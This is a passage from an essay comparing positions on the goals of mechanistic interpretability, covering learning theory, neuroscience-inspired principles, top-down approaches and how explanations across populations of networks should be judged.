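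Learning rates show what such a theory can achieve. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers can't simply copy it from a small model to a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's settings with width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory explains this regularity across models of different sizes without referring to any circuit. But it describes what happens as width tends to infinity, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

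Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour between theorists and interpretability researchers. Theorists would explain why mechanisms form and examine assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, such as that features are directions or that circuits occupy only a small part of a network. Interpretability researchers would identify phenomena worth explaining. Simon and colleagues report that the discovery of induction heads and of circular representations in arithmetic has already prompted theoretical work.

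This resembles the distinction between constitutive and etiological explanation. Interpretability describes how the trained network works, and learning mechanics describes how training produced it. The share of runs that form a circuit seems to depend on training, so learning mechanics is the natural place to look for an explanation.

The division has limits that Simon and colleagues partly acknowledge. They don't expect a theory of aggregates alone to answer questions about meaning, because meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs, for instance. But to explain how often networks learn the right rule for forming questions, we need both a description of the rule and a theory of training. Interpretability researchers could describe the rule, and theorists would then have to include that description in their equations.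 It isn't clear how they would do this, since Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Interpretability researchers have come closest to deriving numbers from mechanisms in such cases, including modular addition and finding the largest of four numbers. The two disciplines may therefore have few shared cases at first in which to test their results against each other.

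### Looking for what stays the same

Hu and colleagues think interpretability needs better reasoning from its own evidence. They draw on neuroscience for six principles, numbered from zero:

0. What researchers find depends partly on how they measure it.
1. The unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, is a hypothesis. Researchers could still decode information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after they excluded the neurons that individually responded to it.
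2. Information that is present may not be used. Much of the human visual system carries information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of it predicts how the person classifies the object.
3. Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region, the bird recovers its song, probably because the sudden silencing also disturbed other areas.
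4. Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, one side of a motor area recovered its activity after researchers silenced it briefly, but neither side recovered in time after they silenced both. Each side can evidently restore the other.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, including seeds and model sizes, and then reconsider whether they chose the right unit.

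The fifth principle concerns populations of networks. (Hu and colleagues use "population" activity to mean the activity of many neurons in one system.) They cite Tigges's finding that an algorithm can persist after the attention heads that carried it out stop doing so, which suggests that the algorithm is the better unit for a general explanation.

This is a good way to find a type of mechanism that many networks share, but it is less useful for explaining a distribution, which describes how networks differ. In modular addition, a researcher who kept only the circles that networks share would lose both the distribution of frequencies and the difference between clocks and pizzas. Hu and colleagues allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism, but how often each variant occurs has no special role in their principle.

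It also leaves open how much has to stay the same. A circuit that forms in 30 of 100 runs isn't invariant across seeds, but its frequency might be, since another 100 runs of the same recipe would probably give a similar count. Researchers could apply the principle to frequencies as well as mechanisms, and ask which changes to the recipe don't change the frequency.

### Starting from the top

Some critics doubt that research should begin with a network's small parts. Large models have billions of weights and spread many functions across the whole network, and people care about how the models behave. On this view, researchers should study high-level behaviour and representations directly, as one might study a flock of birds without examining each bird's muscles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this view, saying that it may be impossible to derive higher-level explanations from lower-level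 ones, and that the behaviour of many interacting AI systems may not follow from an analysis of each system.

Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't have to go through the weights one by one. The curve detector's 50,000 weights carry out an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences, and similar patterns recur throughout the network. They also accept that a function may be spread over many units, since a mechanism's parts needn't be individual neurons. They think that how usefully a given network can be divided up is a matter of degree, which only research can settle.

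Studying a model's internal parts can also reveal problems that average performance hides. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have led anyone to expect this. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. But we can't work out from these units how often CLIP will make the mistake in use, because that depends on how often it sees labelled objects. Kästner and Crook accept that interpretability can't be used to predict precisely how a model will behave in every setting with its own unusual mix of inputs.

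Simon and colleagues answer the critics by adding a third level of study, the psychology of models, which covers their capabilities, personality and goals. They place interpretability between psychology and the physics of learning, and think researchers will probably need all three.

"Top-down" can mean describing one network more coarsely or studying regularities across many networks, and the critics' argument supports only the second. Andy Zou and colleagues' representation engineering is top-down in the first sense, since it looks for high-level concepts such as honesty in a model's activations. They present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, while Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic interpretability in their broader sense. Describing one network more coarsely doesn't bring us closer to explaining a scaling law or a frequency over seeds, because these are facts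 about many networks. To explain them, we need to know how the coarse description varies from network to network, and why.

### What would count as success

These authors disagree about what the field should achieve, and so about how much numbers over populations matter to it:

| Position | Are population-level quantities the field's business? | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Kästner and Crook | They don't say, but they want insights that transfer between systems | People can predict and control a system in new situations |
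| *Evaluating Explanations* | Performance over inputs is, and laws across networks would help | Explanations that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact, and correct about new data |
| Trott | Yes, when they describe how mechanisms vary | A family tree of models that predicts which of them share a mechanism |
| Hu and colleagues | Mainly as a test of what stays the same | Claims about mechanisms that build on one another and yield testable hypotheses |
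| Simon and colleagues | Yes, but mostly for learning mechanics | Formulas that predict quantities such as scaling exponents in advance |

Suppose a theorist correctly predicts, from a network's training data and design, that 30 per cent of runs will form a certain circuit. By Simon and colleagues' standard this would be a major success, and Trott would have part of his family tree, but Kästner and Crook would have learned nothing about how any of the networks works. Now suppose researchers describe every circuit in one large model and can reliably predict and control what it does. Kästner and Crook would have most of what they want, but Simon and colleagues couldn't use the description to predict the next larger model's loss.

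The compact proofs that *Evaluating Explanations* recommends come closest to meeting both kinds of standard, but only for a population of inputs to one very small network.
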